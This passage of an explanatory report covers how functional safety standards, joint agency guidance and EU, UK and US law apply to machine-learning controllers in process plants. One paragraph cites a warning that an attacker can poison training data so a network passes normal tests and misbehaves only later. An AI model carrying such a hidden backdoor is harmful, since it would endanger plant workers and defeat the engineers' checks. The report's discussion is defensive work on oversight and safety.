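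The usual calculation fails here too. Multiplying 17 demands a year by a failure probability of 1 in 50 gives one unprotected demand every three years, which is impossible if a fault occurs only once every 25 years. For this reason, IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand only for safety functions that act no more than once a year. For functions that act more often, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. An optimiser that makes demands more frequent can therefore change which measure applies to a safety function, even if the function itself is unchanged.

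A network inside a safety function, such as one that detects a runaway reaction and shuts off the feed, is at level A1. If the function has to meet SIL 2, it may fail on at most 1 demand in 100. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 independent tests with no failures, and SIL 3 would take 2,995. A simulator could run either number of tests in a day.

But the simulated demands have to resemble real ones. If the simulator omits a kind of runaway that makes up 2% of real demands, and the network misses all of those, it will fail on at least 1 real demand in 50, even if it passes a million simulated tests. Engineers can't test on real demands instead, because at 0.1 a year, collecting 299 of them would take about 3,000 years. TR 5469 therefore calls for engineers to validate the simulator itself, including its assumptions and how closely it reproduces real measurements.

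Keeping the network out of the safety function may be easier. Engineers could use it to find a warning sign, such as a particular combination of temperature and rate of heating, and program that rule conventionally. The network would then be at level B1, and a reviewer could check the rule. The plant would lose whatever the network could detect beyond the rule, but that loss is often acceptable in exchange for a trip that engineers can verify.

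### Architectures that tolerate a wrong network

TR 5469 favors an architecture that stays safe when the AI fails, rather than reliance on a better model alone. It describes having several models vote on the output, in addition to the conventional backups and limits covered in the section on run-time checks. It warns that simple limits on the output may be so tight that the plant mostly follows the limiter, which removes the reason for installing the model. If the monitor is also a learned model, engineers have to justify treating it as independent of the model it monitors.

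Majority voting helps less when networks make errors at the same time. Suppose three networks each give a wrong answer 1% of the time. The majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time if their errors are independent, but about 0.5% of the time if half of each network's errors occur in all three at once. In the second case, the two extra networks only halve the error rate.

To reduce shared errors, the report suggests using different teams, training data, hardware and sensors. Different training data are hard to obtain in a process plant, because all the records come from the same equipment run by the same earlier controller. Different sensors are more useful, since three networks that read the same faulty thermometer can all be wrong.

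### What is still in draft

The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on part 1, the general requirements, closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The final text of the software part was registered on 1 June 2026.

The 2025 voting draft of the new part 1 clarifies the status of AI but leaves most of the detail to other documents. According to the scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft covers Class I software directly and Class II software in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It provides no route for Class III software, but it allows an integrity level for the hardware that runs software of any class, including Class III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer running a network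 that nobody can verify, so a buyer should ask what the certificate covers.

TS 22440 is the successor series to TR 5469. A joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 1 contains requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples. The project for part 1 began in February 2025, according to its entry from DIN, the German standards body (*Artificial intelligence*). The comment period for the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*).

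Owners and suppliers need Part 1 most, because the draft of IEC 61508 relies on the series for Class II. If the new edition of IEC 61508 comes out before Part 1, engineers with a Class II network will know that they need additional requirements but won't have the final text. They can use TR 5469 in the meantime, but it sets no requirements that an assessor could certify against.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

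The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers ordinary control as well as cybersecurity. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies "encourage" owners to follow the guidance, but it is voluntary.

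The agencies recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, and adding AI failure states to safety procedures. They also warn that models can drift when production changes, that false alarms can distract operators, and that operators can lose the skill to run equipment manually. Most of the plant-level uses they list are detecting anomalies, predicting maintenance and supporting operators' decisions. The learned control policies that move valves in Japan and Saudi Arabia have more direct control over the process than most of these examples.

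Human approval works well for an optimiser that proposes new set-points a few times a day, because an operator has time to compare each proposal with the feed, the weather and recent laboratory results. It works badly for a policy that adjusts a valve every minute, because reviewing 1,440 moves a day at 20 seconds each would take an operator eight hours. An operator who has to approve hundreds of nearly identical moves will also probably stop examining them. Approval is impossible for a loop that acts every second.

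For fast loops, people can approve the output limits and the thresholds for switching to the conventional controller ahead of time, instead of approving each move. The guidance's recommendation on thresholds is therefore more useful for these loops than its recommendation on human approval, as long as the switch is automatic. Automatic switching matters because an operator may have only minutes to take over.

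Adding AI failure states to procedures takes little effort and is useful at any speed. A procedure could include steps for operators to follow if the soft sensor freezes, the policy holds a valve at its limit, or the computer running the model stops responding. It should also name the person who can authorise a return to the learned controller.

The draft of IEC 61508 refers to the IEC 62443 series on industrial control systems for security requirements. Under IEC 62443, an owner groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls the connections between them. With a learned model, the zones have to cover the training records, the computer that trains the model and the weights file, as well as the sensors and the controller. If a supplier retrains the model on its own servers, the connection that carries the new weights into the plant also needs protection.

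These controls make tampering harder but don't limit what happens if an altered reading or a poisoned model gets through. TR 5469 warns that an attacker can alter training data so that a network passes normal tests and misbehaves only later. An owner therefore also needs the limits, independent instruments and worst-case tests described in earlier sections.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies its main technical requirements to high-risk systems. A plant's learned model can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs independent assessment under other EU law. As adopted in 2024, the Act's list of such laws includes those on machinery, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. A model can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This second category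 doesn't mention refineries or chemical plants, although a plant that feeds a public gas network might be covered.

The key term is "safety component", which in the 2024 text includes components that perform a safety function and those whose failure endangers people or property. Read broadly, the second category could cover an ordinary controller that can overfill a column. An owner could reply that the independent trip prevents the danger, but that argument depends on how reliable the trip is.

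The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. It also allows a system to keep learning without a new assessment if the provider defined the changes in advance. This is similar to approving a retraining procedure once instead of approving every new set of weights.

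Under amendments that entered into force in July 2026, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as gas and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires independent assessment of safety components that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to ensure safety functions. A network that stops a centrifuge when it detects dangerous vibration could be covered, but one that only sets the centrifuge's normal speed would not be. People could dispute whether a network counts as "self-evolving" if its weights stay fixed after training.

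Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a supplier's article, notes that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive. Compliance is useful evidence, but it doesn't create a legal presumption that a product meets EU requirements.

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, whatever technology they use. The Health and Safety Executive applies this duty to AI and expects owners to assess and control its risks, including those from cyberattacks. The duty already covers learned controllers, but it leaves owners to decide which tests are sufficient and to defend that decision to an inspector.

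The US process safety rule dates from 1992 and doesn't mention AI, but its management-of-change procedure applies to a learned controller in a covered process. The rule also requires owners to document that equipment follows recognised good engineering practice, so a regulator can give weight to a voluntary standard that no law mentions.

### The gap outside the safety system

For a learned controller in the basic process control system, the requirements are uneven.

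| Source | Status | What it means for a learned controller outside the safety system |
|---|---|---|
| US process safety rules | Required for covered processes | Review before a change |
| British health and safety law | Required | Reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Required from December 2027 or August 2028 | Apply only if the controller counts as a safety component in a listed use or product |
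| EU Machinery Regulation, rules on machine learning | Required from January 2027 | Apply only if the model ensures a safety function |
| IEC 61511 | Published standard, voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it | Limits the reliability an owner may claim |
| TR 5469 | Published advice | Levels C and D describe its effect on the safety system |
| CISA guidance | Published advice | Human oversight, thresholds and failure procedures |
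| IEC 61508, third edition | Awaiting publication | Applies if the controller performs a safety function |
| TS 22440 | In draft | Will cover conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment |

None of these sets a numerical robustness test for the controller itself, such as a maximum slope for a soft sensor or a maximum deviation under faulty inputs. The draft of IEC 61508 also excludes a system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own with less integrity than SIL 1 requires. An owner who claims no safety function for a learned controller can therefore avoid all the standard's software requirements, even if the controller determines how often the safety system has to act.

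Applying the full software requirements to every soft sensor would be excessive, since the worst many of them can do is waste steam. A more proportionate rule would cover only learned controllers that can place demands on a safety function. It would require their owners to count those demands and set a limit beyond which they must withdraw the controller, as the previous section recommended for a safety case.
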